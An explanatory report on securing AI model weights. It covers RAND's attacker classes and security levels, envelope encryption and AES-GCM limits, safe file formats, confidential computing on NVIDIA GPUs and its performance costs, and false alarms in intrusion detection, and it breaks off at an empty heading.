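# Encrypting AI Model Weights and Detecting Intrusions in AI Systems

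## What model weights are and why companies guard them

An AI model's weights are the numbers the model learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the training data. The weights then stay fixed and encode nearly all of the model's abilities, so anyone who has them and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

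Companies that build or run AI models have begun to buy two kinds of protection for model weights. Encryption keeps the weights unreadable outside approved machines. Intrusion detection searches the records of the surrounding systems for signs of an attacker.

In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav describe weights as "a very, very long series of numbers", often millions or billions of them and sometimes trillions. The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the space each one takes up. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model that anyone can download from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 397 billion parameters, used here to mean weights. The file is about 397 GB at one byte per weight and 794 GB at two. At four bits, the precision of a compressed version that NVIDIA (2026) released in June, it is roughly 200 GB. Qwen's launch instructions split the model across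 eight GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, so each GPU holds about 50 GB at one byte per weight.

### Where the copies are

A company usually has more than one copy of a model's weights. During training, the weights are in the memory of a training cluster, which regularly saves a checkpoint (a snapshot of the model so far) to storage so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. The finished model goes into a model registry, the catalogue from which engineers deploy approved versions. Inference servers load the model from the registry into memory and use it to answer users' requests. Outside the company, a bank may run the model in its own data centre, and smaller models ship inside phones and cars. Other model artefacts accompany the weights, such as configuration files, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights from later fine-tuning.

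A company that sells only online access to a model may still share the weights with a partner. OpenAI wrote in an October 2023 post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it shared its unreleased weights only with Microsoft.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, warns that attackers can steal a model through forgotten copies, such as backups, leftover checkpoints or a duplicate that a researcher meant to be temporary. Its examples of such breaches involve ordinary corporate data rather than model weights. Attackers obtained Uber's user records through database backups in a less secure environment. In 2023 an access token with overly broad permissions exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations.

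### What a thief gains

Stealing a model's weights mainly saves the thief the cost of training. RAND cites reported figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering. Running a stolen model is cheap by comparison. In 2024, RAND estimated that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights.

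Theft also takes a model out of its developer's control. A company that serves its model over the internet can log requests, refuse some and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy running on someone else's hardware. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the altered model at scale. The gain from stealing a specialised model can be narrower. For example, SecurityWeek points out that criminals with the weights of a bank's fraud detector could study how it recognises fraud and plan around it. The owner of stolen weights may never notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

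Training data and research know-how are also valuable, but companies concentrate on guarding weights partly for practical reasons. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a research idea can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. Weights form a single digital object, often terabytes in size for frontier models, which no one could memorize. A company can restrict access to that object and may be able to detect when someone moves it.

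The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

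### RAND's attackers and security levels

Later work builds on the framework in RAND's study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are common in computer crime, such as unpatched software, guessed passwords and misconfigured storage. Others are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or reconstructing a model from its answers. The rest include tampering with supplies, wiretaps, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

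The study then sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. For each class, it defines a security level (SL), which is the protection a company would need to be likely to stop attackers in that class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of one operation | Some measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
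| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of weights; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Stronger encryption with managed keys; weights on servers only |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Few central copies; copy-resistant interfaces; anomaly detection; decoys |
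| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, or special hardware that cannot output weights |

The table has no separate row for competitors. A rival that hires industrial spies falls under SL3, as does a disgruntled employee. SL2 does not account for insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

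The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with SL1 protection. For forgotten, badly secured copies, they gave amateurs a 20–40% chance and both state classes more than 80%. For bribing or persuading an employee, the estimate rises from at most 20% for a lone professional hacker to 60–80% for a crime syndicate. These numbers are rough averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

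RAND drew up eight urgent priorities for frontier developers, and three of them bear directly on the tools described here. The first is to centralise all copies of the weights in a small number of controlled and monitored systems. Another is to harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the weights, so that even an authorised researcher cannot simply read out the file. One suggested design lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights but caps the output at 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year. At that rate, extracting a four-bit copy of a model the size of Qwen's would take more than fifty years.

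The remaining one is confidential computing, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was the right next step, and equally clear agreement that it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

RAND did not offer the levels as a standard, and it left open which models need which level. Others have since adopted them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that ties its own security commitments to the levels. The developer recommends level 2 for a model that gives an initial degree of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because it thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 4 for a model that begins to automate AI research, provided the whole field does the same.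 *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents its method as a way to get from level 3 to level 4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the scheme to research ideas, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of their own, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is named after the top level.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Encryption at rest covers data in storage, such as on a disk or in a cloud bucket. Encryption in transit covers data moving over a network, such as between a model registry and an inference server. Encryption in use covers data while a processor is computing on it.

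Ordinary practice protects weights in storage and in transit, but not in use. RAND's security levels (SLs) reflect this fairly well. SL1 already includes encryption in storage and over untrusted networks. SL2, which RAND describes as mostly fundamentals and current industry best practice, adds stronger encryption and a key management system, which stores keys and controls who may use them. Protection in use starts only at SL4.

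Encrypting the stored file does not protect the weights while the model is running. An inference server fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into GPU memory. A GPU cannot usefully multiply encrypted numbers, so the weights must be readable during the computation. Because requests keep arriving, they stay in memory for as long as the server is running. On a conventional server, an attacker with full control of the machine can read them there.

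### Intrusion detection and the problem of false alarms

Intrusion detection starts from telemetry, meaning records of which programs ran, who opened which file, which machines exchanged data, what each cloud account did and what users asked of the model. Software searches these records in two main ways. Signature rules match events to known bad patterns, such as a program whose fingerprint is on a list of malware or a connection to an address that earlier attackers used. They are precise but miss patterns nobody has seen before. Anomaly detection builds a picture of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. At SL3, RAND recommends that it look for jumps in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of model output that no human could read.

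Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but it also flags a lot of harmless behaviour. Suppose a company records ten million events a day, ten of which belong to a real attack. A detector that flags all ten, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless events, would raise about 10,010 alarms a day, of which about one in a thousand would be genuine. At five minutes each, checking a single day's alarms would fill more than a hundred eight-hour shifts.

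This is the base-rate problem. If *p* is the share of events that belong to an attack, *d* the chance that the detector flags such an event and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, *p* is one in a million and sensitivity, *d*, is already perfect, so only a lower false-alarm rate, *f*, or a higher *p* can raise the share of alarms that are genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, *f* would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million.

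A company can also reduce false alarms by monitoring fewer machines. If the weights are kept on a few dedicated machines that generate 10,000 events a day, the same 0.1% rate yields ten false alarms a day, which one person can check in a morning. This is a large part of the reason to centralise copies. RAND's SL4 goes further by requiring all communication with the protected machines to fit one of a small set of well-understood uses, with an alert for anything else. Canaries also limit false alarms. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake weights file that no legitimate user has any reason to open, so almost any access to it is worth investigating. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but adds that many experts think them ineffective.

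Encryption limits who can read the weights, and detection is used to find attacks that encryption doesn't stop. A thief who steals a disk of encrypted weights without the key can't use them, even if nobody notices the theft. But if a thief logs in with the stolen credentials of an engineer entitled to decrypt the model, the key management system treats the request as valid and grants it. The company then has to notice that this engineer does not normally copy 400 GB at three in the morning, and it has to notice quickly, because nobody can recall a copy once it is out. A competitor can also train an imitation on the model's answers, bought through an ordinary account, without ever accessing the weights. Encrypting the weights does nothing to prevent this, and the request log is the main place to look for it.

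## Encrypting stored model files and managing the keys

Encrypting a model file is easy, but protecting the key is harder, since anyone who gets it can decrypt every copy of that file. The usual solution is envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the model and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays inside a key management service.

### Envelope encryption step by step

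Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the standard procedure. For a model it works like this:

1. The owner's machine generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the model file with the data key.
3. It sends the data key to the key management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the wrapping key and sends back the result.
4. It stores the encrypted file and the wrapped data key side by side and erases the unwrapped one.
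5. When an inference server starts, it fetches both and sends the wrapped key to the service.
6. The service checks that the server may use the wrapping key, unwraps the data key and returns it.
7. The server decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory.

The wrapping key never leaves the service. This gives the company one place to grant access, withdraw it and log every use.

A key management service can't encrypt the model itself because it accepts only small inputs. Google Cloud accepts up to 64 KiB per request, and Amazon Web Services accepts up to 4 KB. Encrypting the 397 GB Qwen model with Google's service would take about six million requests, whereas wrapping a 32-byte data key takes one.

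### Why a large file needs several pieces

The most common cipher for step 2 is AES-GCM. AES (Advanced Encryption Standard) scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a key. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) extends it to longer data and also detects changes. Besides the key and the data, it needs an initialization vector (IV), a number that must be different for every operation under the same key. For the *i*-th 16-byte block of data, *P*ᵢ, the encrypted block is

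*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES(*K*, *IV* ‖ *i* + 1),

where *K* is the key, ‖ joins two strings of bits and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. AES therefore produces a stream of random-looking masks, one for each block. GCM also computes an authentication tag, usually 16 bytes long, from the encrypted data. If anyone has altered the data, the tag no longer matches and decryption returns an error.

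GCM uses a 32-bit block counter and reserves the value 1 for the tag, so one operation can encrypt at most 2³² − 2 blocks, or 68.7 GB (about 64 GiB). *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the American standard for GCM, makes this a hard limit. The 397 GB file must therefore be split into at least six pieces, and the 794 GB version into at least twelve.

Past the limit, the counter would repeat and AES would produce the same masks again. Reusing an IV with the same key has the same effect. If *C* and *C*′ are two blocks encrypted with the same mask, then

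*C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′,

and anyone who knows one of the original blocks can work out the other. This matters for models because so many of them start from public weights. Suppose a company encrypts a public base model and its own fine-tuned version with the same key and IV. An attacker could download the public model, combine it with the two encrypted files and recover the private weights exactly. Dworkin ranks the rule against reuse almost as high as keeping the key secret.

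In practice, software uses much smaller pieces. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library that encrypts data before upload, splits it into 4 KB frames by default. It derives a new key for each file and builds each frame's IV from the frame's number. As a result, no IV repeats, and a frame in the wrong place fails its check. The Qwen file would become about 97 million frames, whose tags would add roughly 1.6 GB, or 0.4%. Using frames lets the server check each one before using it, decrypt many at once, and read part of the model without decrypting the rest.

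A wider version of GCM may eventually remove the 64 GiB limit. The American standards institute NIST proposed one with 32-byte blocks and a 64-bit counter in its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), but as of June it had not yet written a draft.

### How long decryption takes

Decryption adds little to loading time if the software is good. The fastest published rates here come from *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a code change to BoringSSL, the encryption library in Google's Chrome browser. It compares the new code with the old on several processors, and the rates appear to be for a single core. The storage speeds in the table are round figures for illustration.

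| Step | Speed | Time for 397 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt: AMD Genoa server chip, old code | 4.2 GB/s | 93 s |
| Decrypt: AMD Genoa, new code | 10.1 GB/s | 39 s |
| Decrypt: Intel Emerald Rapids server chip, new code | 14.2 GB/s | 28 s |
| Decrypt: AMD Zen 5 desktop chip, new code | 27.2 GB/s | 15 s |
| Read: 25-gigabit network link | 3.1 GB/s | 127 s |
| Read: one fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 57 s |
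| Read: 100-gigabit network link | 12.5 GB/s | 32 s |

A server can decrypt one piece while it reads the next, so the slower step sets the total time. Reading over a 25-gigabit link takes 127 seconds, which is longer than even the old code takes to decrypt, so encryption adds almost no time. Reading from the solid-state drive takes only 57 seconds, while the old code takes 93 seconds to decrypt on one core, so decryption would be the slower step. Using two cores would roughly halve the 93 seconds, making reading the slower step again.

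Poorly chosen software can be far slower. In *AI-MTD*, Gilkarov and Dubin measured about 19 seconds to decrypt a model of roughly 2.5 GB with Fernet, a general-purpose encryption recipe from a Python library. At that rate, the Qwen file would take about 50 minutes. AES-GCM at 10 GB/s would decrypt the 2.5 GB model in a quarter of a second, so the delay is mostly due to Fernet. Gilkarov and Dubin nonetheless use their result to argue for shuffling the weights instead, which takes a tenth of a second.

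### Who can still read the weights

The same cipher protects against different people depending on where the encryption happens and who holds the wrapping key.

The simplest option is to let the cloud provider handle encryption. Google Cloud encrypts customers' stored data by default, using its own internal key service. This prevents someone who steals or salvages a disk from reading the data. But the storage service automatically decrypts the file for anyone with read access to the bucket (a cloud storage folder), including a thief who logs in as an authorized user. The provider also controls both the data and the keys. Customers can manage the wrapping key themselves, which lets them disable it and see when it is used, but decryption still happens on the provider's machines.

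The owner can instead encrypt the file before uploading it. Anyone with read access to the bucket then gets only encrypted data and needs separate permission to use the wrapping key to decrypt it. The storage provider cannot read the weights unless it also controls the key service. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format designed for this purpose, which encrypts each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) with its own data key and wraps all the data keys with a master key. The file also contains rules about who may have the master key and on what kind of machine the model may run.

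CryptoTensors is meant for distributing models, even through public download sites, to users who have permission to run them. It protects the weights from people who have the file but no key. However, an authorised customer's Python program decrypts the weights, so a customer who controls the machine can copy them. For example, the format would not stop a bank from copying a developer's private model that it runs in its own data centre.

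Encrypted container images can address that case if the company combines them with protected hardware. A container image packages software to run on any suitable server, and companies already have registries to store and distribute these images. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the software company's joint work with Tinfoil, a start-up that runs AI models in trusted execution environments. The model owner puts the weights in an image, encrypts and signs it, and publishes it to a registry. A server receives the key only after its hardware proves what software the server is running, and it decrypts the image only inside the protected memory. The registry, the cloud provider and the server's administrators should therefore see only encrypted data.

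The protection depends on where the decryption key is stored. Google's example configuration for its container operating system stores the keys in a folder on the host machine, so an administrator of that machine can decrypt the image, but the registry cannot. Arm's *Run a confidential container with an encrypted image* instead attaches a label to the image specifying where the protected virtual machine should request the key.

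Red Hat and Tinfoil's work is experimental, and Red Hat warned that it was not part of a supported product. The published code in Red Hat's *Confidential Inferencing* demonstrates the process on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. It encrypts the image with a public key, decrypts it with the matching private key, unpacks the model into a disk held entirely in memory and starts an inference server. This avoids leaving a decrypted copy on a physical disk, but the server needs enough memory to hold the model, which is a serious requirement for a 397 GB model.

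### Signing a model does not hide it

Encryption controls who can read a file, while a digital signature shows who published it and whether it has changed since. To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the files against the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models this way. The tool can use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log.

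A thief can copy and run a signed model file, because signing doesn't encrypt it. AES-GCM encrypts the weights and adds an authentication tag, but the tag can't replace a signature, because anyone who has the data key can alter the weights and compute a new, valid tag. A company that wants its weights to be both secret and traceable to their publisher has to encrypt and sign them.

Signature checks can also miss later changes, because a server normally checks the signature after downloading the file but may read the file from disk much later. Tinfoil (2026) points out that someone who controls the host machine could change the file in between. Its tool, Modelwrap, therefore checks the data on every read. It splits the model into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until a single 32-byte root hash remains. The server's hardware includes the root hash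 in the signed report it gives to users. A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root hash and returns only blocks that match.

The hash tree adds only about 0.8% to the model's size (1/128 + 1/128² + …), because each 4 KB block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes. However, Tinfoil found that verification made loading from a fast solid-state drive take about 80% longer, so a one-minute load would take nearly two minutes. Verification causes no further slowdown once the weights are in GPU memory.

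Anyone can rebuild the tree for a public model and confirm that Tinfoil is serving the published weights. Users of a private model can confirm that it has not changed, even though they can't see the weights. The root hash does not keep the weights secret, so Tinfoil suggests adding disk encryption for owners who don't want Tinfoil to read them.

### Why the file format matters

Some model files can run code when a program opens them. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call almost any function on the machine. The program that opens a model often has access to decrypted weights, keys or cloud credentials. An attacker who persuades an engineer to load a malicious pickle file could use that access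 to copy a valuable model from the same machine. Encrypting the file would not prevent this, because the code would run as soon as the server decrypted and opened it. A signature helps only if the server rejects files from publishers it does not trust.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, introduced the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file has a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions to execute, but it can still contain bad weights, and some models come with separate Python code that has its own risks.

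The layout also affects encryption. A program can read the safetensors header and then fetch only the tensors it needs, which is useful when eight GPUs each load a part of the model. Encrypting the whole file as one unit would hide the header and force the program to decrypt everything first. Zhu and colleagues therefore encrypt only the tensor values and sign the header so that changes to it can be detected. They also put the tags and wrapped keys in the header, so every tensor keeps its offset within the data. However, anyone with the file can read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

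### How encrypted weights still leak

An intruder with an administrator's account may not need anyone else's permission to decrypt model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them. The intruder then edits the key's access policy and decrypts the weights without having to break the cipher.

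The owner can make this harder by running the key service on a machine outside that cloud account. An intruder in the account then can't change the policy, but the owner has to build a secure key service and connect it to the inference servers over an outside network. The key service can also run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the top two of RAND's security levels effectively require this. It is awkward to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage for the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This works better for a model that runs on a fixed set of machines than for one whose operator starts new servers whenever demand rises.

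Changing keys regularly, known as key rotation, limits how long a stolen key remains useful. Rotating the wrapping key takes little work because the company only has to rewrap the small data keys. Google Cloud recommends doing this on a schedule and after any suspected incident. It also recommends using a new data key each time a company writes the data, so data keys need no separate rotation. If a thief has already unwrapped the data key, rotating the wrapping key does not help. The company has to encrypt the whole file again with a new data key, which still does not protect any copy the thief has already taken.

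Unencrypted copies are another weakness. Training usually produces unencrypted weights, which the company encrypts only when the model is ready to deploy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the unencrypted original at that point. Other copies include forgotten backups, researchers' duplicates and the local caches of software that fetches models. For example, the instructions in Tinfoil's *Model weights* show that its preparation tool leaves a download cache on the host until the customer deletes the job. This is harmless for a public model, but an unencrypted cache of private weights would be another copy to protect.

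The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that for unreleased models the code requires an internal register of every device and location that stores the weights. Providers must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage, and protect weights in temporary storage as well as at rest and in transit.

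New files made from an encrypted model are easy to leave unprotected, because a program that reads the decrypted weights and writes a new version does not automatically encrypt the result. A four-bit copy of the Qwen model, for example, is smaller and easier to steal than the original, and may work nearly as well. Adapters can be even more sensitive. When a company fine-tunes a public model, the adapter may contain everything private about the result and be small enough to email. The safest approach is for export software to encrypt these files as it writes them, and for storage rules to reject unencrypted uploads.

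Even if a company encrypts every stored copy, the weights are exposed in memory while the model runs. An intruder who takes control of a running server can therefore copy them without contacting the key management service, whose log will contain only the server's normal request at startup. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, would avoid this exposure but is much too slow for large models. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a single pass through a model of about 100 million parameters took several minutes, and the Qwen model is nearly 4,000 times as large.

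## Protecting weights while a GPU is using them

Confidential computing avoids the slowness of homomorphic encryption by decrypting the weights on the server, but only inside hardware that blocks outside access. This requires two trusted execution environments. One is a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU isolates from the host operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among its tenants. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The other is the GPU, started in a confidential mode that NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation and kept in Blackwell and Rubin. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the result as a separation of roles between the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that provides the computers.

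### From the encrypted file to the GPU

NVIDIA's main technical description of the system comes from Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. For model weights, the sequence is as follows:

1. The CPU starts the confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host software never has, and it blocks the host from reading or changing that memory.
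2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key, using an exchange that doesn't reveal the key to an eavesdropper.
3. The owner's key service checks signed reports from both processors and releases the data key.
4. The virtual machine reads the encrypted model file and decrypts it in its own memory.
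5. The GPU can't read that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again, using AES-GCM and the session key. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read.
6. The GPU copies the encrypted data over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. It checks the authentication tag, decrypts the data and stores the weights in a protected region of its own memory.
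7. The GPU computes with the weights. If the model spans several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

Both ends of the PCIe connection count the messages and use the count as the initialization vector. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the count no longer matches and the check fails.

Along this path, some places hold encrypted weights. Others hold readable weights behind a fence, meaning that the hardware blocks requests from outside.

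| Place | Encrypted? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model file in storage | Yes, with the data key | Storage permissions |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Yes, by the CPU | CPU blocks the host |
| Inside the CPU's cores | No | Isolation within the chip |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Yes, with the session key | Tags and message counts reveal changes |
| Memory of Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs | No for Hopper; apparently not for Blackwell | Firewalls on the GPU; memory inside the chip package |
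| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | No | One virtual machine has all the GPUs and switches |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | Yes | As for Hopper, the GPUs belong to one virtual machine |

A firewall blocks the CPU from reading the protected region of GPU memory over PCIe, and another blocks other GPUs. Any part of the GPU that can write outside the region has to encrypt what it writes. Confidential mode also turns off a debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic readings about the card's health.

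Leaving NVLink unencrypted exposes users' data more directly than weights, because each GPU normally keeps its share of the weights in its own memory and the links carry intermediate results. Someone tapping the links would first see material derived from users' requests, although enough inputs and outputs of a layer could in principle reveal its weights too. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's product page for the Rubin generation describes a protected domain that covers a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

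### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Sellers are inconsistent about whether GPU memory is encrypted. NVIDIA's product page states that its technology "encrypts and protects data during execution", but NVIDIA's reference architecture describes data as unencrypted only during execution. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists GPU memory among the places where weights stay encrypted. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

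NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their main memory, known as HBM. This memory is in the same package as the processor, where the usual tools for tapping a memory connection can't reach it. NVIDIA relies on the package and the firewalls to protect it.

The B200, a data-centre GPU from the Blackwell generation, appears not to encrypt its memory either. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe one procedure for both generations, in which the GPU decrypts data when it arrives and then processes it. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) mentions encrypted traffic to memory for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, which uses external memory chips. The entry for the B200 has no such statement. NVIDIA doesn't explicitly rule out memory encryption on the B200, but it would be strange to announce the feature for one card and omit it for a more expensive one.

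It is less clear whether Rubin encrypts its GPU memory. The product page says the system "protects" that memory, which could mean either encrypting it or blocking access to it. The passage on Rubin's HBM4 memory in NVIDIA's technical introduction to the platform gives capacity and bandwidth but does not mention encryption. Until NVIDIA states otherwise, a buyer should assume that weights are readable inside the GPU package in all three generations.

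This matters mainly against someone with a laboratory who can open the package and probe the memory, because the fence stops an intruder who controls the host software from reaching the memory that way. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that confidential mode addresses.

### Where the time goes

The GPU works on unencrypted numbers, so the arithmetic runs at full speed. The delays come from moving commands and data in and out of the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 2026 post with benchmark results, identifies two kinds of overhead.

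The larger one for inference is usually the time it takes to submit work to the GPU. The CPU controls the GPU by launching kernels, which are small programs such as one matrix multiplication. In confidential mode, each launch has to pass through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without protection and 15.7 with it, on a single B200. The added 12 microseconds are trivial for a long computation, but generating one more token can take nearly 200 short ones. If *n* is the number of launches per step, the extra time is roughly

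*n* × 12 microseconds.

In a test program with about 181 launches per step, the formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 3.7 milliseconds, as the step went from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, so the formula gives a minimum. Asad and Grunseid also saw the delay per launch rise to 31 microseconds on a machine with eight protected GPUs.

Submitting work in fewer, larger pieces reduces the slowdown. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can launch them all with one command. With the entire step in one graph, the test program ran only 4% slower in confidential mode. Real inference software often splits the step into many graphs. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the widely used vLLM still made about 185 submissions per step, and its output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second in confidential mode. Serving more users at once makes each step longer and spreads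 the fixed delay over more tokens.

A related delay occurs when the server copies newly chosen tokens back to the CPU. Normally this copy overlaps with the next step, but in confidential mode the server waits for it to finish, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA recommends moving the copy to a separate thread, as do Asad and Grunseid.

The other drawback NVIDIA names is lower bandwidth from the CPU to the GPU. The CPU has to encrypt everything it sends, and the software currently uses about one core per GPU for this. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Adding threads did not help, and 16 threads cut the rate by almost half.

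The bandwidth limit matters mainly when a server loads a model. Eight GPUs would each receive about 50 GB of the 397 GB Qwen model. If all eight transfers run in parallel, loading takes about one second without protection, 5 seconds at 10 GB/s and 14 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Reading the file over a 100-gigabit network already takes about half a minute, so the added delay would matter little for a server that loads one model and keeps it for days. A service that keeps swapping models in and out of GPU memory would have the delay every time it loads one.

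Newer hardware could make the bounce buffer unnecessary. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU join the CPU's protected environment, so the hardware encrypts the connection directly. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support it. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their system.

Their measurements also show a slowdown missing from NVIDIA's list. Encrypting NVLink reduced bandwidth between B200 GPUs by 11–18% and made small transfers take about four times as long. Better software can't eliminate this slowdown, but a company can arrange a model so that the GPUs exchange less data.

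### NVIDIA's benchmark and the 98% headline

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B at FP8 (one byte per weight) in an Intel TDX virtual machine on an HGX B300, a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each request had 1,024 or 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. The table shows how much worse the system performed with confidential mode on. "Token time" is the median time per output token, and NVIDIA reports a slowdown as a negative change.

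| Concurrent requests | Throughput loss, 1,024 in | Throughput loss, 8,192 in | Token-time penalty, 1,024 in | Token-time penalty, 8,192 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |

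The claimed performance with protection is 98% of normal in the post's subtitle and "up to 98%" in its introduction. Only two of the 14 combinations reached that level. The average throughput loss was 3.9%, or 4.9% with short inputs and 2.8% with long ones. A company that needs 100 GPUs for a service would need about 104 with protection at the average loss, and about 108 in the worst case. That is still a small increase, but the 98% figure reflects NVIDIA's better results and isn't typical.

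The post also lists time to first token (the delay a user notices before an answer starts to appear) among the measurements, and the text introducing the table mentions it, but the table has no column for it. NVIDIA measured steady operation, so the results don't cover model loading either.

The software setup probably also made the measured slowdown smaller. NVIDIA used two recent changes to the inference software that reduce the slowdown from confidential mode. It also ran the unprotected baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up communication between GPUs. A company that already uses this option might lose more speed than the table shows when it turns protection on.

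### What other measurements found

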